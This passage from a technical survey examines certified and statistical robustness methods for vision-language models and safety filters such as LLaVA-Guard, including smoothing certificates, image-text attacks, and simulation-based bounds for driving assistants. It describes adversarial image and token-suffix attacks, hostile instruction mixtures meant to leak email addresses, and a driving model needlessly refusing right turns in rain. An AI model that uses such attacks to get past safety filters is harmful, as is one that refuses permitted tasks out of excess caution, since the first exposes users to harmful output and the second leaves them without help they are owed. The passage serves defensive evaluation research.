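The reasoning for the vote, which averages zeros and ones, also applies to S, which averages numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting the noise can change either average by only a limited amount. For example, if noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.98 with the original, S is 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed features of any picture within 0.5 of the original then have a cosine of at least 0.82 with the original features. A program has to estimate S from samples, so a certificate also needs a lower confidence bound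 on S.

Encoders without special training perform poorly on noisy images. Xia and colleagues therefore add one network that removes noise before encoding and another that corrects the features afterwards, leaving the encoder unchanged. With these additions, the average radius within which a CLIP encoder's cosine similarity stays above 0.5 rose from 0.33 to 0.89 on 100 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5.

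### From similar features to the same decision

For a classifier that compares cosines, a bound on the features can also certify the decision. Let a and b be the original picture's cosines with the best caption and a competitor, and let ρ be the cosine between the two captions. The best caption stays ahead of that competitor as long as the new features have a cosine with the old ones above:

γ = √( 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

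With γ taken for the closest competitor, the certified radius is:

R = σ ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹( (1 + γ)/2 ) )

This requirement is hard to meet when the lead is small. If a − b is 0.04 and ρ is 0.9, as in the earlier example of a path between prompts, γ is 0.996, so an encoder with an average cosine of 0.98 under noise gets no certificate. With a lead of 0.8 and two unrelated class vectors (ρ = 0), γ falls to 0.82, and the same encoder gets a radius of about 0.49 when σ is 0.5.

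The results on real photographs follow this pattern. For ImageNet, Xia and colleagues trained a vector for each class, which gave wide leads. In image-to-text retrieval, the model had to find the right caption among many similar ones in the COCO collection. The table shows the share of pictures for which the model's answer, using the extra networks, was both correct and certified. SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

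| Model and task | σ | Correct without an attack | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet classes | 0.50 | 95.9% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet classes | 0.50 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| CLIP, COCO captions | 0.25 | 56.1% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP 2, COCO captions | 0.25 | 67.7% | 20.6% | 16.0% |

On ImageNet, ordinary randomized smoothing (voting) and Feature-space Smoothing gave similar certificates with the same encoders. For CLIP, the average radius was 0.83 with voting and 0.82 with Feature-space Smoothing.

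### The fall in attack success

Xia and colleagues measured the effect of their defence by running three existing attacks on LLaVA-1.5, with changes of up to 16/255, to try to make it describe a picture of the attacker's choice. The attacks succeeded for 88% to 94% of pictures without the defence and for 1% or 2% with it. A revised version of the paper, in which the attacker has full access to the encoder and the added networks, reports success rates of 3% to 6%. Under these attacks, the defended model described 63% to 71% of the pictures correctly, compared with 1% to 3% for the undefended model. Both models described 92% correctly without an attack.

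The proof covers none of those attacks at full strength, because a change at 16/255 can be many times longer than the average certified radii, which were around 1 or less. The theorem also describes an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but the experiments used four copies in the first version and eight in the revised one.

The proof also covers only the encoder. It doesn't limit how LLaVA's text can change when the features change slightly, and the measured cosine similarity between original and attacked features doesn't predict this well. Under the same attack, TeCoA, an encoder trained on attacked images, kept a cosine similarity of 0.67, but LLaVA described only 21% of pictures correctly with it. The smoothed encoder had a lower similarity, 0.59, but LLaVA described 65% correctly. Xia and colleagues say that certifying the full text generator would be difficult and take a lot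 of computation, and they present their method as a practical compromise.

The experiments also showed that attacks reduced LLaVA's accuracy far more than random noise did. Without the defence, it classified 80.4% of pictures correctly under random noise and 3.8% under the strongest attack.

A better attack might still defeat the defence. When Xia and colleagues attacked their smoothed CLIP classifier directly, accuracy hardly changed as the L2 budget grew from 0.5 to 16, falling from 86.4% to 85.6%. Either the classifier is much more robust than the proof can show, or the attack works poorly against random noise. In a separate test on LLaVA, doubling the L∞ budget to 32/255 raised attack success from 0.2% to 24.2% and cut accuracy to 35.2%.

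The defence takes little time to run. On one graphics card, LLaVA took 0.53 seconds per picture with a single copy, 0.89 seconds with eight noisy copies, and 4.04 seconds with 64.

### Certifying a score instead of a class

A vote does not distinguish a slightly bad answer from a very dangerous one. In *CeTAD*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure the distance in meaning between a malicious response and the intended one, and use smoothing to certify that distance. They argue that their measure captures differences that ordinary cosine similarity misses.

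A generalisation of the voting theorem limits how much a change to the image can raise a score averaged over noisy copies. Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and the average is 0.05. With σ = 0.5, a change of L2 length 0.5 can raise the average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 1), or 0.26. At that average, about a quarter of the answers could still score 1, so the limit does not guarantee that any one answer is safe.

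Yin and colleagues also add noise to the embeddings inside the model, aiming to protect against changes to the image's structure as well as its pixels. A radius in embedding space measures how far an embedding can move, so a guarantee about images also requires a bound on how far a change to the pixels can move the embedding. The noise inside the model does not provide that bound.

### Reusing samples for new captions

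CLIP users can add classes at any time by writing new captions, and each new set of captions creates a new classifier. Certifying each classifier from scratch would mean encoding perhaps 100,000 noisy copies of every picture again. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reuse the work done to certify earlier classifiers.

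Incremental smoothing starts with a certificate for similar captions. Suppose those captions won at least a share p of the votes, and the old and new classifiers disagree on at most a share ζ of noisy copies. The same class must then win at least p − ζ with the new captions, so the radius is at least:

σ Φ⁻¹( p − ζ )

If p is 0.99, ζ is 0.01 and σ is 0.25, the radius falls only from 0.58 to 0.51. When disagreement is rare, about 10,000 noisy copies are enough to bound it, instead of the 100,000 in a full run. But other researchers designed the technique for small modifications to networks, and changing the captions can alter CLIP's answers much more than those modifications do. On ImageNet, even an adapted version ranged from slightly slower than certifying from scratch to 1.68 times as fast.

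Storing the embeddings of the noisy copies worked much better. New captions don't change how CLIP encodes a picture, so the program only has to compare the stored embeddings with those of the new captions and count the votes. This was 46 times as fast and still produced a valid certificate. The drawback is the storage required. If each embedding has 512 four-byte numbers, 100,000 of them take up about 205 megabytes per picture.

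Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with samples from a multivariate normal distribution fitted to them. This was 137 times as fast as starting again, but the results are no longer certificates because nobody has bounded the error of the fit. Some of the estimated radii were slightly larger than those from ordinary smoothing, though subtracting one percentage point from the winning share almost always removed the excess in their tests.

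## Certifying changes to the image and the text together

Most of the noise-based certificates in the previous section cover changes to the image while the text stays fixed. But a user who can upload a picture can usually edit the text as well, and some harm depends on both. For example, the caption "Look how many people love you" and a photograph of an empty desert are each harmless alone but insulting together.

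A system that checks the picture and the text separately lets through pairs that are harmful only in combination. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses two benchmarks that contain such pairs. SIUO is designed for them, while HoliSafe also includes pairs in which the picture, the text or both are harmful on their own.

A good score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a model combines the picture and the text. If every request about a given picture has the same label, a model can succeed from the picture alone, as *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) explains. The paper addresses this with groups of four pairs, which match a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that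 ignores the text gives both pairs with the hazardous scene the same score, so it can rank the unsafe pair first in at most half of the groups, and a rule that ignores the picture has the same limit. A small classifier applied to a model's internal values ranked the unsafe pair first in 95.8% of groups.

A certificate for this kind of harm needs an input region of image-text pairs. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) define one in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. The attacker may change up to d tokens of the text and also move the image by an L2 distance of up to ε.

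### Why separate certificates do not add up

Suppose one certificate shows that a filter still outputs "unsafe" for every picture within ε of the original if the text is unchanged, and another shows the same for every text with up to d changed tokens if the picture is unchanged. Neither certificate covers a pair in which both have changed.

Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to show that this gap matters. It uses the likelihood ratio from the proof for images, which is how often noise produces a given copy after the attack divided by how often it does so before. The worst possible filter again flags the copies with the lowest ratios. If the noise on the image is independent of the noise on the text, a pair's ratio is the text's ratio times the image's ratio.

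Their example has two possible noisy texts, *a* and *b*, with printed ratios of 1 and some large number M. Those values can't both be right, because the ratios must average 1 over the original noise. The argument works if the ratio for *a* is below 1. For instance, suppose noise turns the original text into text *a* 75% of the time and text *b* 25% of the time, and the attack reverses these shares, so the ratios are 1/3 and 3. Suppose also that the attacker moves the image by a distance of σ, the standard deviation of the image noise, and that the filter flags 90% of the original noisy pairs.

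| Attack | Share of noisy pairs still flagged, at worst |
|---|---|
| Image only | 61% |
| Text only | 70% |
| Both | 42% |

If the system decides by majority, it is safe against either change alone but not against both together. The worst filter flags copies with text a unless the image noise exceeds 2.50σ in the direction of the attack, and copies with text b unless it exceeds 0.30σ. Because the image cut-off depends on the text, separate thresholds for the image and the text can't describe this filter.

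One can still apply the two bounds in sequence. The text bound reduces 90% to 70%, and the image bound then reduces 70% to 32%. Applying the image bound first gives 20%. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but the joint calculation gives a higher one.

### One threshold for both inputs

Delattre and colleagues apply their method, hybrid randomized smoothing, to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels a picture and a text as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. They add Gaussian noise to the image, which a denoising network then cleans up. In the text, they replace each token in a chosen part with a random other token, with probability β. The calculation has five steps:

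1. Run the filter on 10,000 noisy pairs and compute a lower confidence bound p on the share that it labels "unsafe".
2. For a text budget d, work out the probability of each noisy text z before the attack, P(z), and after it, P′(z). The text's ratio is γ(z) = P′(z)/P(z).
3. Find the threshold t at which pairs with a joint ratio of at most t make up exactly the share p of the original noisy pairs.
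4. Calculate what share of the noisy pairs after the attack falls in the same set. No filter that starts from p can do worse.
5. Certify the budgets d and ε if that share is above the filter's decision threshold, τ.

Step 3 solves this equation for t, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution:

Σ P(z) Φ( ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ(z)) ) = p

Step 4 then gives:

worst share = Σ P′(z) Φ( ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ(z)) − ε/σ )

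In the example above, t is 2.46. A real text has a huge number of noisy versions, but γ depends only on how many of the d positions match the original and how many match the attacker's text. The program can therefore group the versions by these two counts and add up roughly d² groups, which takes less than a second.

The image noise also removes a difficulty with text-only certificates. In the example, every copy with text b has the same text ratio, so no threshold on that ratio selects exactly 90% of the copies. The worst filter has to flag all copies with text a and 60% of those with text b. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a knapsack problem that allows fractions of an item. Gaussian noise makes the joint ratio vary continuously, so exactly one threshold always works.

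Changes to the text are still much harder to certify than changes to the image. After an attacker changes d tokens, the old and new texts almost never produce the same noisy copy unless the noise replaces all d of them, which has probability β^d. A worst-case filter might flag only copies that the new text never produces, so even if the filter flags all 10,000 noisy copies of the original, the share of noisy copies it is guaranteed to flag after the attack is at most about β^d. With β = 0.25, this limit is about 25% for one changed token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five.

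No majority vote could be certified under those conditions. Delattre and colleagues instead have the filter report "unsafe" whenever the share of flagged copies exceeds 0.000046, a threshold they take from Chen and colleagues.

### Results on pairs from Hateful Memes

For their main test, Delattre and colleagues started from Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures. They discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged on their own and used an image-editing model to erase the writing from the pictures. They kept the 400 pairs in which LLaVA-Guard passed the picture alone but flagged the picture and caption together. Since LLaVA-Guard chose the pairs, the test can't reveal harmful pairs that LLaVA-Guard misses.

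To compare methods, Delattre and colleagues used 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate. The joint certificate allowed a mean image distance of 3.76 when the attacker could add one token. Noise on the image alone gave 3.99 but did not protect against text changes. The joint certificate's mean text budget was 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for noise on the text alone. In their slides, they conclude that the joint certificate loses little.

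The averages leave out pairs for which both methods failed, and 3.76 and 3.07 don't belong to the same guarantee. At three added tokens and an image distance of only 0.5, the method certified 38% of pairs with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing, even when the image hardly changed. The β^d limit explains this, because a certificate for five tokens requires that at most two of the 10,000 noisy copies escape the filter. The suffix attacks that Chen and colleagues tested added 20 tokens.

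The image distance is small too. In a 224 by 224 image, an L2 ball of radius 3.76 contains an L∞ ball of radius only about 2.5/255.

A higher replacement rate certifies longer additions for fewer pairs:

| β | Mean text budget | Mean image distance at that budget | Pairs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 59% |
| 1 | 8 | 4.6 | 41% |

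All four percentages are rounded multiples of 1/17 (the first is 14/17), so this test may have used very few pairs. The last row is also less impressive than it looks, because at β = 1 the noise replaces every added token and the filter receives practically no information about what the attacker wrote. The budget of 8 is just the longest addition considered.

Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for noise on the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of that time. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the mean image distance from 2.07 to 1.55 and the mean text budget from 1.48 to 1.23. Even the slower version's means are far below 3.76 and 3.07, so the means evidently depend heavily on the pairs or settings.

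Delattre and colleagues also tried MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark, without retuning. Only 7.5% of its 1,680 samples were harmful solely when the image and text were combined. For those samples, the mean text budget was 3.62 tokens and the mean image distance was 3.37, so the results on memes were not limited to that collection.

### Where the attacker can edit the text

Those text budgets cover only tokens added at the end. The method pads the original text with filler tokens, treats added tokens as replacements for filler, and applies noise only to the filler. Because the original words stay intact, LLaVA-Guard still labelled 91% of pairs correctly at σ = 1.0 and β = 0.25.

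Doing this in practice requires knowing where the original text ends. An application that adds a user's comment to its own fixed prompt has this information, but a filter that receives a finished message from a stranger does not. If the filter left the attacker's words free of noise, the certificate would not apply. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem in text-only tests, so they applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens.

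If the attacker can change any token, the noise has to cover the whole text. LLaVA-Guard's accuracy then falls to 33% at the same noise levels, and the mean text budget falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for noise on the text alone. For most pairs, then, the joint method can't certify even one changed word. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the pairs themselves, because one word can decide whether a caption is harmful. In their example, changing "love" to "hate" in the desert caption can flip the filter's label to "safe", though that would arguably be the filter's mistake, since "Look how many people hate you" is no kinder.

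Their general point still holds, and it limits what any text certificate should claim. For 50 harmful text requests, Chen and colleagues marked the fewest tokens whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. On average, a correct filter could keep its answer for at most 2.12 arbitrary token changes. Counting changed tokens also treats replacing a word with a synonym as equal to replacing it with its opposite. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* proposes a finer measure, for text alone, that also includes how far each changed token moves in embedding space.

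### The effect of a very low decision threshold

For changes to the image alone, the certified radius with a decision threshold τ is:

R = σ ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) )

With a majority vote, τ is 0.5 and the last term is zero. With τ = 0.000046, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, so the threshold alone adds 3.91σ to the radius.

Delattre and colleagues don't state σ for the comparison on 100 pairs, but the mean text budget matches the one in their test at σ = 1.0. σ can't have been 0.5, because even if LLaVA-Guard had flagged all 10,000 noisy copies of a pair, the image-only radius would be at most 3.61, less than the reported mean of 3.99. At σ = 1.0, a pair flagged in only half of its noisy copies would get an image-only radius of 3.91, which comes from the threshold alone and exceeds the joint radius of 3.76.

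This low threshold makes an "unsafe" verdict easier to preserve, because the certificate fails only if the share of "unsafe" labels drops below 0.0046%. They call the threshold conservative for that reason, but acknowledge elsewhere that smaller values give larger radii and tolerate weaker confidence. They also expect the results to be "qualitatively stable" when the threshold changes, but text-only tests by Chen and colleagues suggest otherwise. With masked tokens, the mean certified text budget in those tests fell from 1.64 at a threshold of 0.000046 to 0.89 at 0.01, and to zero at 0.1.

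A low threshold makes the smoothed filter more likely to flag harmless inputs. Suppose LLaVA-Guard labels one in every 1,000 noisy copies of a holiday photograph and its caption "unsafe". That share, 0.001, is about 22 times the threshold, so the smoothed filter should report "unsafe". A filter that always reported "unsafe" would get perfect certificates for every harmful pair, just as a model that always refuses never gives harmful instructions.

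Delattre and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate on harmless pairs. They checked that Gaussian noise alone doesn't cause "unsafe" labels, but this doesn't show how often harmless pairs exceed such a low threshold. The groups of four described above would be well suited to measuring that rate, because each contains three harmless pairs made from the same scenes and requests as the harmful one.

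The threshold comes from a test of false alarms, but on different inputs. Chen and colleagues took harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of questions for chat models, and ran text-only filters on 100,000 noisy copies of each. If a filter flags none of them, one can conclude with 99% confidence that its true rate of false alarms on that prompt is at most:

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000046

They say this gives no general guarantee about harmless inputs, because they chose the threshold using the same prompts. It provides even less evidence about LLaVA-Guard, which is a different model and also receives images.

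By the same formula, a deployed filter would have to process about 100,000 copies of a harmless pair without flagging any to establish with 99% confidence that the pair is below the threshold. At the speeds Delattre and colleagues report, this would take 7 to 26 minutes per pair on an H100.

Using fewer copies would let attacks through. Suppose an attacked pair stays above the threshold, as the certificate guarantees, but only barely, and the filter reports "unsafe" if it flags any copy. With 10,000 copies, it would catch the attack only 37% of the time, and with 100 copies, less than 0.5% of the time. The certificate would still be true, because it describes the exact share of copies flagged over all possible noise.

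Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 examples, changing both the image and the text. At the certified budgets, they report a "Safe" figure of 74%. They describe this figure in two different ways, but their discussion makes sense only if it is the average share of noisy copies labelled "safe". With four more tokens, it rose to 90%. They conclude that the defence held because a violation would require a share above 99.995%. Under a majority vote, the attack would have succeeded on at least some examples. The test also estimated each share from only 1,000 copies, too few to distinguish 99.99% from 99.999%.

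### Keeping random pieces of both inputs

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies changes to several inputs at once without adding noise. It divides each input into basic elements, such as pixels, video frames or words, and keeps a small random selection from each. It runs the model on many such selections and takes a vote over its answers. The attacker may change a limited number of elements in each input by any amount, as in an L0 ball.

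The proof rests on the chance that a random selection contains none of the changed elements. If input i has nᵢ elements, the program keeps kᵢ of them and the attacker changes rᵢ, that chance is approximately:

A = (1 − r₁/n₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂/n₂)^k₂ × …

Selections without a changed element get the same answer as before, so the attack can affect at most a share 1 − A of the votes. The winning answer is safe if its lead over the runner-up is at least 2(1 − A).

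In one test, Wang and colleagues combined a road photograph of 465,750 pixels with a depth image of the same size, and kept 9,000 pixels of the photograph and 1,000 of the depth image. If the attacker changes ten pixels in each, A is about 0.81, so the winning label for a pixel needs a lead of about 39 percentage points. In the other test, on recognizing emotion from video and sound with up to eight elements changed in each input, MMCert guaranteed the right answer for more than 40% of clips, while an earlier method that sampled from both inputs as one pool guaranteed none.

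Delattre and colleagues tried this approach with LLaVA-Guard on about 100 of their meme pairs and certified none. When they kept half the tokens and half the image patches, LLaVA-Guard flagged only 12% of the selections on average. Keeping 5% reduced this to 1.8%. Keeping one input whole and 20% of the other didn't help.

An insult like the desert caption depends on a few particular words and image details, whereas a road covers thousands of pixels, most of which aren't needed to recognize it. If the harm depends on two words and two patches, a random selection of half the words and patches keeps all four only about one time in 16.

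That explanation is plausible, but the comparison was unfavourable to MMCert in two ways. Wang and colleagues had trained their models on incomplete inputs because accuracy was low otherwise, whereas LLaVA-Guard was tested without such training. The decision threshold also seems to have been different. Delattre and colleagues report that no pair exceeded the threshold at any level of selection, but the average share was 12%, so at least 12 of the 100 pairs must have been above 0.000046.

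With half of the elements kept, the lower threshold would probably have made little difference, because certifying even one changed word requires a share above 50%. With 5% kept, a share of about 10% would certify one changed word together with one changed patch, and a few pairs might have reached that share.

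## Estimating the probability of safe behaviour over many scenes

A certificate based on noise covers only inputs close to a given one. The developer of the driving assistant also needs to know how often it answers correctly across all the scenes it will be used in. This calls for the weaker form of specification from the first section, which requires the answer to be safe with probability at least p when the image and text are drawn from a distribution D. Anyone who can query the model, whatever its size, can test this by drawing scenes from D and counting the safe answers.

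### From a count to a bound

Suppose a model gives k safe answers in n independent scenes. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, finds the range of true rates that are compatible with that count. For 95% confidence, the limits are:

lower limit = the rate at which k or more safe answers would have a probability of 2.5%

upper limit = the rate at which k or fewer safe answers would have a probability of 2.5%

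For 12 correct answers in 200, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 3% to 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, which an earlier section used, would give 0% to 16%. If someone repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the Clopper–Pearson intervals would contain the true rate.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large sample. A run of n scenes without failures rules out a failure rate of q or more at 95% confidence if (1 − q)ⁿ is below 5%, so n has to be at least about 3/q.

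| Failure rate to rule out | Scenes needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A single failure raises the last number to about 4.7 million. Even one wrong answer in a million may be too many, because a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each consulting the assistant once a second, would get a wrong answer every 17 minutes on average. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider the testing needed for "five nines" (99.999%) infeasible for robots. At one minute per trial, the 299,572 trials in the table would take 208 days without a break.

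The scenes also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive are closer to one sample than to 3,000, because a model that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this problem in a test on graphs by counting each graph as one trial, rather than counting 16,000 related questions about the graphs' edges separately. Chaudhary and colleagues add that the tools in the test must not carry anything over between runs or change during the test. A company that updates its model halfway through breaks the second rule.

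### A program for braking in rain

Lumos, which Chaudhary and colleagues released in December 2025, is a programming language for specifications of this kind. A program describes how to make one random test case, and Lumos runs it n times and computes the interval. In the program for braking in rain, each run has five steps:

1. Start from a small graph whose nodes represent the vehicle, a barrier, an empty road and rain.
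2. Pick the barrier or the empty road, with equal probability, and place it ahead of the vehicle.
3. Turn the result into a command for Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, which sets up the scene in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator renders the view from the vehicle.
4. Send the picture to the model with the question "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
5. Read the correct answer from the graph ("yes" for the barrier, "no" for the empty road) and check whether the model's answer matches.

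This works even though there is no formula for a road barrier, because the correct answer comes from the graph and not from the pixels. It also makes the specification easy to change, since switching from rain to a clear noon, for example, means editing one line.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran three tasks in two kinds of weather. In the right-turn task the road is always clear, the question is "Is a right turn possible?" and the correct answer is always "yes". In the object task a barrier always stands ahead, the question is "Does a building block the vehicle's route?" and the correct answer is always "no". These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

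| Task | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Right turn | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Object | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The two models date from 2023 and 2024, have about seven billion parameters each, and are far weaker than current models, so the numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about models deployed today.

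Some of the numbers also don't fit the stated 200 pictures per test. Qwen2-VL's score for right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which would be 166.4 correct answers, and an interval from 50% to 62% is narrower than 200 samples would give. A sample of 250 would fit both. The difference is too small to matter much. A larger problem is that each of the twelve intervals could miss the true rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 46%.

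The braking task has two kinds of error: stopping on an empty road, which is a nuisance, and driving at a barrier, which can kill someone. In clear weather, LLaVA was right at most 30% of the time, so it was wrong in at least 70% of scenes. Only half of the scenes are empty roads, so even if it got all of those wrong, at least 20% of all scenes were errors involving a barrier. It therefore failed on at least 40% of barriers. Qwen2-VL did much better in rain, but it could still be missing many barriers. A true rate of 79% would leave 21% of scenes wrong, and if all of those had barriers, it would be missing 42% of them. Separate intervals for scenes with and without barriers would show how often each model misses a barrier, and computing them would require no more images.

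### Is it unsafe to refuse a right turn?

Chaudhary and colleagues put the most stress on Qwen2-VL's score of 3% to 10% for right turns in rain, which they call a critical safety risk. However, neither this task nor the object task can show whether a model uses the image. A model that answers "yes" to every question would score 100% on right turns, including at a junction full of pedestrians, while one that always answers "no" would score 0% on right turns and 100% on the object task.

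In the failure that Chaudhary and colleagues print, Qwen2-VL answers that a right turn "is not advisable" because visibility is poor. This arguably answers a different question, since a turn can be possible without being advisable. A nervous but sensible driver might say the same in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the model as overly cautious.

A separate condition should cover needless refusals, which are the same kind of failure as a chat model refusing harmless requests. They still matter, because a car that stops at a junction for no good reason can be hit from behind, and an assistant that refuses nearly every right turn in the rain is little use where it rains often. A better specification would include junctions where turning is dangerous, require "no" there, and report the error rates for safe and dangerous turns separately. The current test shows that rain changes the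 model's answers a great deal, but LLaVA's missed barriers in clear weather are more worrying.

A yes-or-no question also leaves out what the vehicle does next. *STADA* (2026) instead tests driving systems in CARLA against rules about the course of a whole drive, written in a formal language that can express 110 of the 114 applicable rules in a chapter of Virginia's traffic code. Whole drives take longer to simulate than single pictures. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, save time by simulating short pieces, such as a straight road or a roundabout, 1,000 times each and combining the results to estimate the safe share for longer routes. Most estimates were close to those from full simulations, but one was off by 12 percentage points, because a car rarely enters a roundabout in the state from which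 the separate simulation started. A Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't allow for that kind of error. (The controller they tested was not a vision-language model.)

### From the simulator to the road

A bound from Lumos holds for the pictures that its program can draw. Real rain leaves drops on the lens and real barriers are dented, and nothing in the statistics limits how much such differences matter. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out that a bound based on simulation alone can be biased for this reason. Their method, SureSim, corrects the bias by running some scenes twice, once in the simulator and once in reality:

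estimate = average simulated result over all scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenes

Suppose the driving assistant is right in 92% of 10,000 simulated scenes. An engineer also stages 200 of those scenes on a test track, and the assistant is right in 90% of them in the simulator but 80% on the track. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 82%. A poor simulator makes the confidence interval wider but doesn't make it invalid.

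Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picks up objects. In one test, the arm was controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model (it takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements). SureSim used 60 paired trials and up to about 2,100 further simulations, and matching its intervals with real-world trials alone would have taken over 20% more trials. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.59. When they left out the one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

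That saving is modest, and it was for estimating average performance, where 60 trials are informative. For rare failures, the number of real trials would still limit the estimate. The method also assumes that the simulated and real scenes come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the paired trials used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used 3D models from another collection, filtered to be similar.

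### Who chooses the distribution

Half of the braking scenes in Lumos contain a barrier, compared with perhaps one scene in 1,000 on real roads. A model that never stops would score 50% on the Lumos scenes and, at that rate, 99.9% on real roads.

Results for robots show how much this choice can change the estimated success rate. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 91.1% of trials with the usual camera and 16.8% with the camera moved. The interval around the second figure is only two percentage points wide. The policy would score about 84% if one trial in ten had a moved camera and 54% if half did, and all of these figures would be statistically sound.

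The type of disturbance matters as much as how often it occurs. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the robot-control model π0.5 succeeded in 74.0%, 71.5% and 70.0% of trials under three increasing strengths of random image noise. Under defocus blur, it succeeded in 72.5%, 27.0% and 0%. Averaged over the three strengths, the success rate is 72% for noise and 33% for blur, and a company could truthfully report either figure as "robustness to poor images".

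A guarantee can also depend on a distribution that is easy to overlook. In Corsi and colleagues' system, a large model interprets the camera image and the instruction. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the robot's action, using the large model's output along with distance sensors or the robot's position. A verifier looks for regions of the small network's inputs where its actions are safe whatever the large model outputs. The guarantee is that, with a stated confidence, at most a fraction ρ of the certified region is unsafe. This fraction treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, but a robot spends most of its time in a few situations. Their bound on the actual rate of violations therefore multiplies ρ by a measure of how concentrated the robot's time is. If ρ is 0.1% and the robot visits some inputs up to 100 times as often as an even spread would imply, the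 bound is 10%.

No statistical method can determine which distribution is right, but a regulator or customer can ask for the program that generated the scenes. A short program in a language like Lumos is easier to inspect than a folder of test pictures.

### An attacker does not draw at random

Three million scenes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in a million. If the scenes come from ordinary driving, that may be acceptable. But an attacker, as the first section noted, doesn't draw inputs from D, and how rare failures are under D has little to do with how hard they are to find. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites an earlier finding that OpenVLA, another robot-control model, succeeded at 95% of tasks on a standard benchmark but at under 5% after an attack that changed the image by up to 16/255. The 95% was a fair estimate only for unaltered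 images.

A defender can also search for rare failures. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a text model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Besides Clopper–Pearson intervals, they use the model's internal values to estimate which beginnings of an answer are most likely to turn harmful, and explore those first. This search gives a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, even when harmful answers are so rare that ordinary sampling would probably never produce one.

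Defenders of statistical certification reply that D can include attacks. Chaudhary and colleagues do this for text models, using random mixtures of instructions meant to make a model reveal an email address. They put 50 random mixtures in front of each of ten prompts based on the Enron emails, then used Beaver, the single-prompt tool from an earlier section, to bound the chance of a leak. They found that Qwen3-4B reveals private addresses with a probability of at least 24%, averaged over the ten prompts.

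However, the paper's tables give the same 24% without the hostile instructions. In both cases, the figure comes entirely from three of the ten prompts, for which the chance of a leak is at least 79%, while the certified minimum for the other seven is zero. The experiment shows that a distribution of attacks is easy to write down, but it isn't evidence that these attacks work.

A bound over known attacks is useful for comparing two versions of a chat model, or for checking that an update hasn't undone a defence. But it covers only attacks that somebody has put into the program, so a new method falls outside D. A further problem is that attackers can adapt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that multiplying per-turn safety rates gives no valid bound against someone who chooses each message after reading the last answer.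 So a 99% safety rate in single turns doesn't guarantee a rate of about 90% over ten turns against such an attacker.

### Retention Score

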